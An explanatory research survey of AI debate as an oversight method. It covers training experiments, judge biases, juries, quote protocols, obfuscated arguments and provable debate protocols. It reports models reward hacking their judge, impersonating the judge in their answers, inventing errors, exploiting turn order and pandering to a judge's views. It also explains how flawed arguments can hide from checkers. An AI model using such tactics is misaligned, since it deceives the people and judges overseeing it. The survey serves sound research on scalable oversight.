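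The proponent can learn this lesson only if it chooses its own claim. If the developer assigns the claim, the proponent can only learn to argue better for what it is given. The earliest experiments assigned answers, so they tested whether training improves the arguments and the judge's verdicts, not whether it makes a model's own claims more accurate.

### Two experiments with hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt by the AI company Anthropic, which trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for assigned answers to two-choice questions about a text the judge could not read. Software checked and labelled the quotes, as it later did in Khan and colleagues' debates.

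In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models failed to engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough to argue over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write one opening statement without seeing the other's. Each statement was supposed to address the most obvious objections in advance.

Each side's reward was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the other answer. If the judge is 75% confident in a side's answer, that side's reward is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and it grows without limit as the judge approaches certainty. Radhakrishnan also added a score from a preference model, but found that the debaters learned about as well without it.

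The debaters could quote as much of the text as they liked. Quoting all of it would have removed the information gap the experiment was meant to study, so Radhakrishnan monitored the amount quoted and was ready to penalise a sharp rise, but the amount stayed roughly constant.

Training made the debaters more persuasive. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy also rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But Radhakrishnan was training the judge at the same time, on questions with known answers, and each accuracy figure averages over debaters of different strengths, so the gain reflects a better judge. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, and accuracy fell considerably when one side was much stronger than the other.

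*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests the debaters' contribution more cleanly, because Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed during the debaters' training. They trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, first on debates that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had collected, and then by having it debate itself about stories hidden from the judge. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from the same two studies. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

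At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence at the end of the debates that followed from it. Arnesen and colleagues then trained the debater to prefer the better speech in each pair, by an amount that depended on how much better it was. For rewards r₁ and r₂, the target probability of preferring the first speech was

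1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If one speech leaves the judge 75% confident and the other 55%, the target is about 80%. With 75% and 73%, the target is about 53%, so the debater learns little from a difference that may be noise. Arnesen and colleagues also tried the logarithm of the judge's confidence and its log-odds as rewards. Debaters trained with these rewards narrowly lost to one trained with the confidence itself.

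The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version at the start of self-play. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points. Training a consultant in a similar way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

| What the judge read | Accuracy, averaged over stages of training |
|---|---|
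| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate scored nine points higher than a single consultant, and seven of those points came from giving the judge a case for both answers. Letting the debaters reply to each other added at most two. The debaters often accused each other of misreading the story, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that such rebuttals affected the judge's verdict.

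After self-play training, the debater quoted 96% more words than it had at the start. The consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though this decrease was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to an argument with better evidence, which would give debaters, but not consultants, a reason to quote.

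Versions of the debater that won more often with the training judge also won more often with an untrained GPT-4o judge, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so some of what they had learned probably worked only on their training judge.

### Letting the proponent choose its answer

Experiments in 2026, mostly in mathematics, let the proponent choose its answer. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), some of whom had tested weak judges in 2024, trained a model to solve competition-style problems and to criticise its own solutions. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model scores each solution without a critique.

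The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge read each exchange eight times and decided each time whether the proponent's final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proponent, the proponent received a reward of 0.75 and the opponent 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one run that rewarded correct answers directly.

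Without an opponent, the proponent soon began to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a problem known as reward hacking. Training with an opponent kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and the proponent's accuracy held up.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems kept out of training |
|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, with opponent | 74.7% |
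| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding an opponent closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The two-point gain is based on three runs without an opponent and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate reached the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Holding accuracy steady is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right time.

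The method worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the opponent's critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the opponent won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, prevented this but also left the opponent less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

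Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. This weaker judge was most accurate when the proponent could reply to the critique, and it then came close to the stronger judge's accuracy without a reply. The reply made no difference to the stronger judge's accuracy. This is some support for giving the proponent the last word in a quote debate, especially if the judge is weak.

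Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used a similar design but got a different result in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, their main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems were the harder ones in MATH, a standard collection. With this judge, debate training made the proponent's solutions more accurate than training without a critic did, but less accurate than training on correct answers did.

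Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In debates where the critic spoke twice, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable after the first 50 training steps. The proponent's accuracy still kept rising. Wells and colleagues think the proponent still had an incentive to give its best solution, even if the judge would probably reject it. For example, if the judge accepts 15% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the correct ones still earn more on average, so the algorithm favours them.

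This evidence is preliminary. Wells and colleagues ran each condition once, and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. When they used Qwen3-30B as the judge too, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly. Kenton and colleagues, whose own problems left more to learn, say that Wells and colleagues' debaters could solve most of their problems before training, and think this is why the debaters' reasoning had to be cut short.

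The critic may not need to learn. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues imitated training by choosing the most successful of several drafts, on tasks that included programming and formal proofs. Improving both sides this way worked about as well as improving only the proponent against a fixed critic. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Choosing among drafts can find only tactics that the model already uses occasionally, so it may understate what a trained critic can do. A developer of a quote protocol could start with a fixed critic that searches well, which is simpler and can't learn new ways to mislead the judge, but the proponent might learn which counter-quotes that critic always misses.

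### What carries over to claims with quotes

The experiments with stories used checked quotes but assigned the answers, while those with mathematics let the proponent choose its answer but had no outside sources to quote. None of these experiments trained an opponent to search the web for a counter-quote to a claim the proponent had chosen, so the case for training models to debate with quotes has to combine results from different tasks.

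The most transferable result is probably that an opponent can stop a proponent from exploiting the judge. This may be harder with factual claims. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when answers are less clear-cut than in maths.

When the judge was weak, the opponent routinely made up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. In a quote debate, software would catch made-up quotations but not cherry-picked ones. If the judge can't recognise cherry-picked quotes, training will reward them.

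The choice of training claims matters too. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the model without an opponent learned to please the judge sooner, and its accuracy on new problems suffered. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. The same is probably true of factual claims. A proponent that learns to quote official-looking pages can do so on any subject, but it has to find the right evidence for each claim separately, such as the right trial of Supplement S or the right census of Birmingham.

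In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the opponent with the correct answers, using solutions from a fixed proponent. The opponent learned to recognise which solutions were correct, but learned only slowly to convince the judge. An opponent may therefore find the decisive counter-quote and still lose, perhaps because the judge changes its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently to reward a good explanation.

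### Arguing for what the model believes is false

If a developer assigns opposite answers to two debaters, one of them has to defend a wrong answer. In the experiments with stories, this gave the model practice in finding genuine quotes for false conclusions, the habit the protocol is meant to correct. Because both roles shared the same parameters, this practice also shaped the honest debater. Wells and colleagues point out that assigning answers also departs from the original proposal, in which nobody has to lie.

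Letting the proponent choose its claim solves only half of this problem, because the opponent still gets more reward for attacking a true claim than for accepting it. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their opponent to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did by the end, since the reward for conceding was close to zero. An opponent told to report when it finds no counter-quote would probably stop doing so for the same reason.

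A developer could reward the opponent for reporting nothing. If an objection earns 1 − p, where p is the judge's confidence in the claim, and a report of nothing earns 0.2, objecting earns more only if it brings that confidence below 80%. This might protect well-supported claims from weak objections, but the reward would need careful tuning. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, training that allowed draws did no better than training without an opponent. A developer could also give the opponent its own parameters, so that the model people eventually use is never trained to attack true claims, but this would double the memory needed for the models.

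Rewards can also train a model to ignore an instruction to lie. Kenton and colleagues told some proponents to give wrong answers, and early in training one wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". These proponents eventually ignored the instruction and solved the problems about as well as the others, because correct answers earned more reward. An opponent told to mislead a weak judge kept inventing errors because they fooled the judge. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether training can remove a learned tendency to deceive, which is much harder to remove than an instruction to lie.

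In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and disputed questions. They repeated and reworded each question, and kept the 145 on which every model was consistent. The models then debated one another before a weaker judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand.

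Carro and colleagues see this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The support is weak because the questions had no established right answers and the judge had its own preferences. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models argued which side. If the debaters' beliefs mostly matched the judge's preferences, they would win more often when defending those beliefs even if they argued no better.

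In another part of the study, however, GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view, without being told which were which. It usually rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, and found that they offered more evidence. A judge therefore shouldn't treat clear writing and plentiful evidence as signs that a debater believes its case.

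When Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, the model also often chose to defend the judge's view. A proponent that is free to choose its claim can therefore end up saying what the judge wants to hear. A developer can reduce this risk by not telling debaters who will judge them, but they may still learn a fixed judge's preferences over many rounds of training.

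### Judges that keep making the same mistake

If a judge makes mistakes at random, the rewards become noisier and training takes longer. A judge that makes the same mistake whenever it reads a certain kind of argument is more dangerous, because debaters can learn to use that argument. Suppose a judge trusts any web page that looks like a medical journal, so it gives 90% confidence to false claims with a quote from such a page, but an average of only 80% to true claims. Averaging eight readings by the same judge doesn't remove the error, since it affects all eight.

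People also make systematic mistakes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges are subject to hindsight bias and to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on an initial figure. A proponent might learn to open every debate with a dramatic number. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies such errors as a weak point in both the institute's and Anthropic's plans for debate.

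Voudouris and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in theory. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the work shows that systematic errors by a judge could let a dishonest debater win, and that a jury of different judges might reduce the risk. In the fake journal example, suppose two more judges are not fooled and each give the false claim 10%. The jury's average confidence falls from 90% to about 37%, so the debater no longer gains from the trick. If one of the two shares the first judge's weakness and also gives 90%, the average is about 63%, and the debater is still rewarded too much for a false claim.

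In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues tested juries of language models told to hold a true or a false general belief about each subject. The models read a debate and then discussed it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in juries of seven that mixed different models and personas. In juries of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance.

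Minority judges also changed their answers at different rates in the two kinds of jury. In juries of copies, minority judges who had been given the true belief abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those given the false belief abandoned a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed juries, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. This suggests that discussion among copies can spread an error. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy in juries of three copies from 49.0% to 44.0%.

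*SLMJury* (2026) formed every possible jury of three from five small models and had each jury vote, without discussion, on whether answers were right or wrong. The best jury scored 89.61% and the best single judge scored 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Neither study trained debaters against a jury, so neither shows how long a mixed jury would stay reliable as debaters learn to find the weaknesses its members share.

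### Signs of trouble in the transcripts

A rising reward can mean that the proponent is improving or that it has learned to exploit the judge, so developers have to read what the debaters write. One warning sign is text about the verdict instead of the question. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proponent without an opponent, it began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. In a quote debate, a debater might similarly label its own quotes "verified", so software should delete any such label that it did not add.

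Objections that would fit any claim are another bad sign. Wells and colleagues' critic repeatedly called solutions incomplete or insufficient, whether or not they were correct. A developer can test for this by attaching an objection to a different claim and checking whether it still sounds reasonable. Kenton and colleagues' opponent looked for trivial ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real. An opponent in a debate about Supplement S might complain that a trial report doesn't name the placebo's brand.

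In Wells and colleagues' longer debates, the critic learned to exploit the turn order by agreeing with the solution at first and condemning it in the final turn, when the proponent could no longer reply. They suggest having both sides submit their last statements at the same time, or heavily penalising the critic when the proponent can show that a criticism is spurious. In some of Kenton and colleagues' runs, debaters also used more bold type, capital letters and accusations as they learned what swayed the judge.

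Software can easily track changes in quoting. If quotes suddenly get longer, a debater may be trying to overwhelm the judge. If they get shorter, or the debater repeats the same passage in every turn, assertion may be working better for it than evidence, as it apparently did for Arnesen and colleagues' consultants. More failed quote checks would suggest that the penalty is too small, or that the software has started to misread its sources.

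The judge's explanations are equally worth monitoring. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without an opponent, the explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, and the judge began to accept unjustified steps. The judge's parameters were fixed, so the proponent's writing must have caused both changes.

A steady win rate can hide all of these problems, because two sides that improve at the same pace keep winning about as often as before. Kenton and colleagues therefore set later versions of each side against earlier versions of the other and found that both had mostly stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. Developers can also compare transcripts from different stages, preferably without knowing which stage each came from. Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates this way and judged that the trained debaters had become better at finding evidence for their side.

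## Moving from one quote to several

In the exchange about Supplement S, the proponent had already used its only quote, so it could not show that the later trial might have tested a smaller dose. A second quote would solve that problem. The format is easy to extend because a debater can write several of GopherCite's units of claim, title and quote in a row, and Menick and colleagues meant these units to fit into larger tasks such as debate.

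More quotes also bring difficulties. Several may repeat the same source. The judge has to combine quotes of different strength and spend longer reading, and some claims need a chain of quotes in which one bad link undermines the conclusion. Designers can limit the number of quotes, allow one reply to each quote, make the two sides narrow their dispute to a single step, or ask them for a joint summary of what they agree on, though each of these rules has drawbacks.

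### Five quotes from one trial

Suppose both trials of Supplement S tested the same dose. Adding their counts gives 432 colds among the 2,100 people who took the supplement and 464 among the 2,100 who did not, a relative reduction of about 7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 17% to an increase of about 5%, so the supplement may do nothing.

The proponent now adds four quotes. A press release says that the supplement cut colds by half, a newspaper reports a fall of 50%, a pharmacy's website promises half as many colds, and the introduction to a later article gives a relative risk of 0.50. All four quotes are genuine, and all describe the small trial. A judge can go wrong by counting quotes, since there are now five for the claim and one against, or by looking at the numbers but mistaking the five quotes for five trials.

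| How the judge counts | Colds with the supplement | Colds without it | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trial once | 432 of 2,100 | 464 of 2,100 | 7% | 17% reduction to 5% increase |
| Small trial five times, large trial once | 480 of 2,500 | 560 of 2,500 | 14% | 23% to 4% reduction |

The repetition doubles the apparent benefit and makes an inconclusive result look statistically significant. The claim that the supplement halves the risk is still far outside the interval, but the judge would now accept the weaker claim that it prevents some colds, which the two trials don't establish.

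The opponent could quote a line from each document that identifies the original trial, such as its registration number, but this takes four counter-quotes. One counter-quote is enough if a recent review reports that a search for every trial of Supplement S found two. If the documents give the raw counts, the opponent can also point out that they match. Two separate trials of this size would produce the same pair of counts only about 1% of the time, even if the underlying risks were identical.

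Software will miss many of these repeats because the wording differs. If it compares meanings instead, it can mistake new evidence for a repeat. For example, PROClaim's novelty filter could reject an independent replication because its report looks much like that of the original trial, even though a replication is the most valuable evidence the proponent could add.

It seems better to require each debater to name the study or record behind every quote. The judge would then count all quotes with the same origin as one, and do the same for all quotes with no stated origin. This fits Lipman's burden of proof. However, it would undercount genuine evidence whose origins are poorly documented, such as two eyewitness accounts in a newspaper that doesn't mention whether the witnesses had spoken to each other.

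Adding up the counts can hide a real difference between trials. If the two trials had measured the same effect, chance would produce a gap as large as this one only about one time in twenty. The judge should therefore ask whether the dose or something else differed before relying on the 7%.

A joint summary would help here. The two sides could agree that there are two trials, that five of the quotes describe the smaller one, and how many people caught colds in each. The judge could then focus on the dose. But the game is zero-sum, so the proponent gains nothing by admitting the repetition. To address this, the judge could treat a debater's unexplained refusal to accept a point as agreement with it. However, if the debaters are copies of one model and misread a page in the same way, their summary will contain an error that nobody has a reason to check.

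### What a quota leaves out

Capping the number of quotes is the simplest way to limit the judge's reading. If each quote is 150 words long with its context and explanation, one quote per side adds up to 300 words. Five quotes per side, each with a reply of the same length, add up to 3,000 words, or about 12 minutes of reading.

On AXRP, Irving suggested saving some of that time by letting the judge speak during the debate. He had come to think that keeping the judge silent until the end, as in the 2018 design, was a mistake. A debater who expects to win could ask what the judge currently believes and change strategy if the answer reveals a misunderstanding. A debater with several quotes could also skip those the judge already accepts.

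Under a quota, the judge decides without hearing some of the evidence, so the rule for interpreting the rest matters a great deal. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) compares such rules in the model that Lipman later described. Each of five equally important points favours one of two debaters, and a listener tries to side with the debater favoured by most of them. The debaters know all five points and cannot lie. In the basic version, each may raise only points in its own favour, and the listener hears two points in total. The five points can be split between the debaters in 32 ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of these lead to the wrong decision under each rule.

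| Rule | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins by showing any two points | 10 |
| One debater speaks and must show two points that are next to each other in the list | 5 |
| One debater speaks and must show two of points 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters show one point at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One debater shows a point and the other answers with one, under the best rule | 3 |
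| One debater lists three points without proof and loses if the other disproves one | 0 |

When any two points are enough to win, a debater with only two of the five always wins, which accounts for the ten mistakes. Grouping the points helps because a debater with three must have two in the same group, whereas most debaters with only two have them in different groups.

When debaters can reply, the best rule makes the strength of a reply depend on what it answers, as in Lipman's account. A poorly matched reply is taken as a sign that the debater had no better one. Glazer and Rubinstein think that people reason like this in ordinary arguments. They asked 38 students which of four cities with rising education levels would best counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok. Half chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although every city counted equally. When the evidence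 was about Amsterdam, 78% of a different group of 62 students chose Brussels.

A judge can draw similar conclusions from quotes. If the opponent answers a trial in adults with a trial in children, it probably found no contrary trial in adults, provided it searched well.

Rules that people can easily state may do worse. Glazer and Rubinstein considered a rule that refers only to whether a city is in the Far East, so that a Far Eastern city must be answered with a Far Eastern city. This rule leads to seven mistakes, while asking a single speaker for two cities from the same group leads to four. Adding an opponent can therefore lead to more mistakes if the judge can follow only simple rules and both sides can make very few points.

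The rule that allows no mistakes is the most promising for quotes, though Glazer and Rubinstein mention it only briefly. In a debate about a supplement, the proponent would list the trials that it says found a benefit, and the opponent would quote the result of one that did not. The judge would learn about the whole list by reading one quote. But the rule depends on the opponent knowing which entry is false. It also penalizes a proponent who is right overall but has made one honest mistake.

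### When a few revealed facts mislead

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* analyses a more general model, in which some facts can matter more than others. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey describe the world as an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is a quantity that depends on some of them. Two debaters who can see every feature each name an answer, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge updates correctly on every revealed feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Each debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate and the further the other debater's answer is from that estimate.

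This "feature debate" works if the true answer depends on N features or fewer, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe several ways this happens.

One side may need much more evidence than the other. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge gives each a 50% chance. After an honest proponent has shown that six of them hold, the judge still gives the claim a probability of only 1 in 16. The opponent only has to avoid revealing any of the other four.

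The verdict may also depend on the last piece of evidence. For example, a series of appeal courts might overturn a conviction, restore it and overturn it again. Each quoted ruling reverses the one before, so a judge who thinks further appeals are unlikely will be confident after every quote but wrong after about half of them. If the debaters reach their quote limit before the final ruling, the judge can reach the wrong verdict.

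A debater can also raise a doubt that takes longer to answer than to raise. An opponent might quote a report that the factory making Supplement S once recalled a contaminated batch. The proponent must then use a quote to show that the trial used a different batch. A rule allowing one reply to every quote protects the proponent if one reply is enough, but in Kovařík and Carey's model a single misleading point can take any number of replies to explain away. The rule also lets whoever offers the most quotes decide what the debate is about.

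Evidence is easier to combine when the pieces are independent. The judge can then add up their weights using logarithms of the odds:

log-odds after = log-odds before + the sum of log [P(quote | claim true) / P(quote | claim false)].

In this case each side should reveal its strongest evidence, and the order makes no difference. The judge's remaining error depends on how much evidence each side had to leave out. Suppose the judge initially gives the claim a 50% probability. The proponent has five quotes that each double the odds in favour of the claim, and the opponent has 20 that each divide them by about 1.4. A judge who saw all 25 quotes would lower the probability to about 3%. With a quota of five per side, the judge sees all of the proponent's evidence but only a quarter of the opponent's, and raises the probability to about 85%.

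The opponent can avoid this if a published review covers its 20 studies, since one quote from the review can then represent them all. A quota therefore works best on well-studied questions, and works badly when the evidence on one side is spread across many small reports that nobody has reviewed together.

The formula also applies to repeated quotes. Suppose a trial result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A judge who starts at 50% should move to 75%. If the judge treats five reports of that trial as independent, the odds become 243 to 1 and the probability rises to 99.6%. The judge should instead ask how likely each new quote is given the quotes already heard. Once the judge knows the trial's result, a newspaper is about as likely to report it whether or not the supplement works, so the report adds almost nothing.

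Kovařík and Carey also suggest swapping the order of the speakers as a check. If this changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. If both sides present independent evidence from strongest to weakest, the judge can stop once the losing side's remaining turns cannot change the verdict. For example, suppose one side needs to multiply the odds by eight and has two quotes left. If its last quote only doubled the odds, the remaining two can multiply them by at most four, so the judge needn't read them.

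### Narrowing a chain to one step

Some claims need quotes that build on each other. Suppose the proponent claims that an employer would save money by giving staff Supplement S. The proponent needs evidence about how many colds the supplement prevents, how many days of work an employee misses per cold, what a day of work is worth, and what the supplement costs. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, all four are right only about 66% of the time.

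Under a narrowing rule, the opponent picks the step it thinks is wrong, and the rest of the debate is about that step. The judge reads the outline of the argument and then only the quotes that bear on that step. If the judge examined every step instead, there would be much less reason to have an opponent.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes lessons from trying such rules with people who debated physics problems. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters gave vague answers and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. Barnes and Christiano therefore had each side state a set of claims and object to the other side's claims, and the next round covered one claim and the objection to it.

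This let a debater mislead with true statements. If every claim is accurate but together they suggest something false, an honest opponent has no false claim to challenge. So Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer was better, given everything both sides had said in that round. The opponent could choose to debate that question instead of a single claim. The five quotes from one trial of Supplement S are an example, since each is accurate but together they mislead.

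Words can also change their meaning between steps. The trial might count only infections confirmed by a laboratory, while the figure for lost working days covers anything employees called a cold. A proponent who has left the term vague can later choose whichever meaning is convenient. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy about what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. In debates between people, who can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

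Dishonest debaters could also keep a debate going forever by choosing the same question again and again. To discourage this, Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next. They also changed how probability answers were scored. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and one debater puts it at 99.99%, rewarding the answer closer to the outcome would favour that debater 98% of the time. Their scoring rule penalises the exaggeration heavily enough in the other 2% of cases to discourage it.

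Narrowing is a poor way to judge evidence whose strength comes from many pieces taken together. If 20 small studies point in the same direction, the opponent can pick any one and truthfully show that it is weak. The judge would have to decide separately how much the studies establish together, which brings back the need to read all of them.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A narrowing rule relies on the opponent knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

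Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks a number X and makes two claims, that there are none below X and that there are none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest proof. They were more worried about the physics problems, where they could build flawed arguments that looked much like sound ones.

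In general, a debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each of them in the same way, which gives four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements and still only one is false, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

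The honest opponent can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound long argument, and the judge cannot easily tell the two situations apart. Honest arguments about the physics problems also became long. Two of them had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. In another, the honest debater expected to lose if the judge looked at one particular step, because the debater had not considered which Wikipedia quotes would be available to support it.

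A long research report can have a similar weakness without anybody intending it. Suppose its conclusion depends on 200 quoted facts, each with an independent 99.5% chance of being right. About 63% of such reports will contain at least one error, but an opponent who checks ten of the facts will find an error in only about 5% of reports.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can rely only on arguments in which random checking would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. Such an argument either has few enough steps to search or is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many of the steps are wrong. Below their post, a reader suggested having both sides write out their full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but would work only for arguments short enough to write down.

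Many factual claims meet that condition. For example, the whole case for and against Supplement S fits on a page. The problem is more serious for the conclusions of a report with hundreds of citations, where quotes seem most needed because nobody will check every citation.

### Protocols with proofs

Several researchers have since looked for debate rules with a mathematical guarantee against such arguments. They model a judge's opinion on a simple question as an oracle, meaning something a procedure can get answers from but cannot inspect.

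Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It is called doubly efficient because an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation and the judge needs to check very little. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024), a post about the work, discusses how extensions of the model relate to the problem that Barnes and Christiano found.

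Both sides must first agree on a step-by-step procedure for answering the question. Some steps call for human judgment. One debater, Alice, goes through the procedure and states at each step how likely a "yes" is. Her opponent, Bob, can stop her at any step he thinks is wrong, and the judge then checks only that step. Because the procedure is explicit, Bob can repeat each step himself, so Alice cannot hide a flaw in a part that only she could work out.

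*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a version for judgments that vary from one occasion to the next. It requires that small errors in the steps change the final probability by at most K times their size. To settle a dispute, the judge repeats the disputed judgment 192d² log 100 times, where d is 150K rounded up, and compares the average with Alice's figure. Even with K = 1, this takes more than 19 million repetitions. The proof is about how the amount of work grows with the size of the problem, so its constants are not practical advice.

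A systematic review of Supplement S would come fairly close to the procedure this method needs. The reviewers could agree in advance which databases to search, which trials to include and how to pool the counts, and Bob could dispute a single decision. Most arguments from quotes have no such procedure. And when an argument branches into many sub-claims, the debaters' work still grows with the total number of sub-claims, even if the judge checks only the end of one branch.

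In prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If there is one flaw somewhere among Alice's many sub-claims, Bob can lower all of his estimates slightly. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she cannot show which estimate is wrong.

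This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that slight changes in the estimates don't overturn its conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out further limits of the guarantee. The proof shows that debaters who play well are honest on all but a small share of questions, but it doesn't guarantee honesty on any particular question. Bob's winning strategy may also depend in complicated ways on how Alice cheats, which makes it harder to learn in training.

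Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, people would accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it were correct and supported it. Suppose Alice lists 66 out of 99 papers as meeting both conditions. If most of the 99 don't, at most 49 qualify, so at least 17 entries on her list are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching a false entry with one random pick, and about a 95% chance of catching at least one with ten.

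If Alice lists only 50 papers out of 99, one false entry overturns the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and Alice must then break that sub-claim down. After an agreed number of levels, the judge checks the final sub-claim.

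Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, one run of the protocol catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at every level, checking the entire argument would require examining 970,299 end points.

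An argument is highly sensitive in this sense when any one of many possible errors could overturn its conclusion by itself. An argument that depends on one large trial is not highly sensitive, because Bob knows exactly which trial to check.

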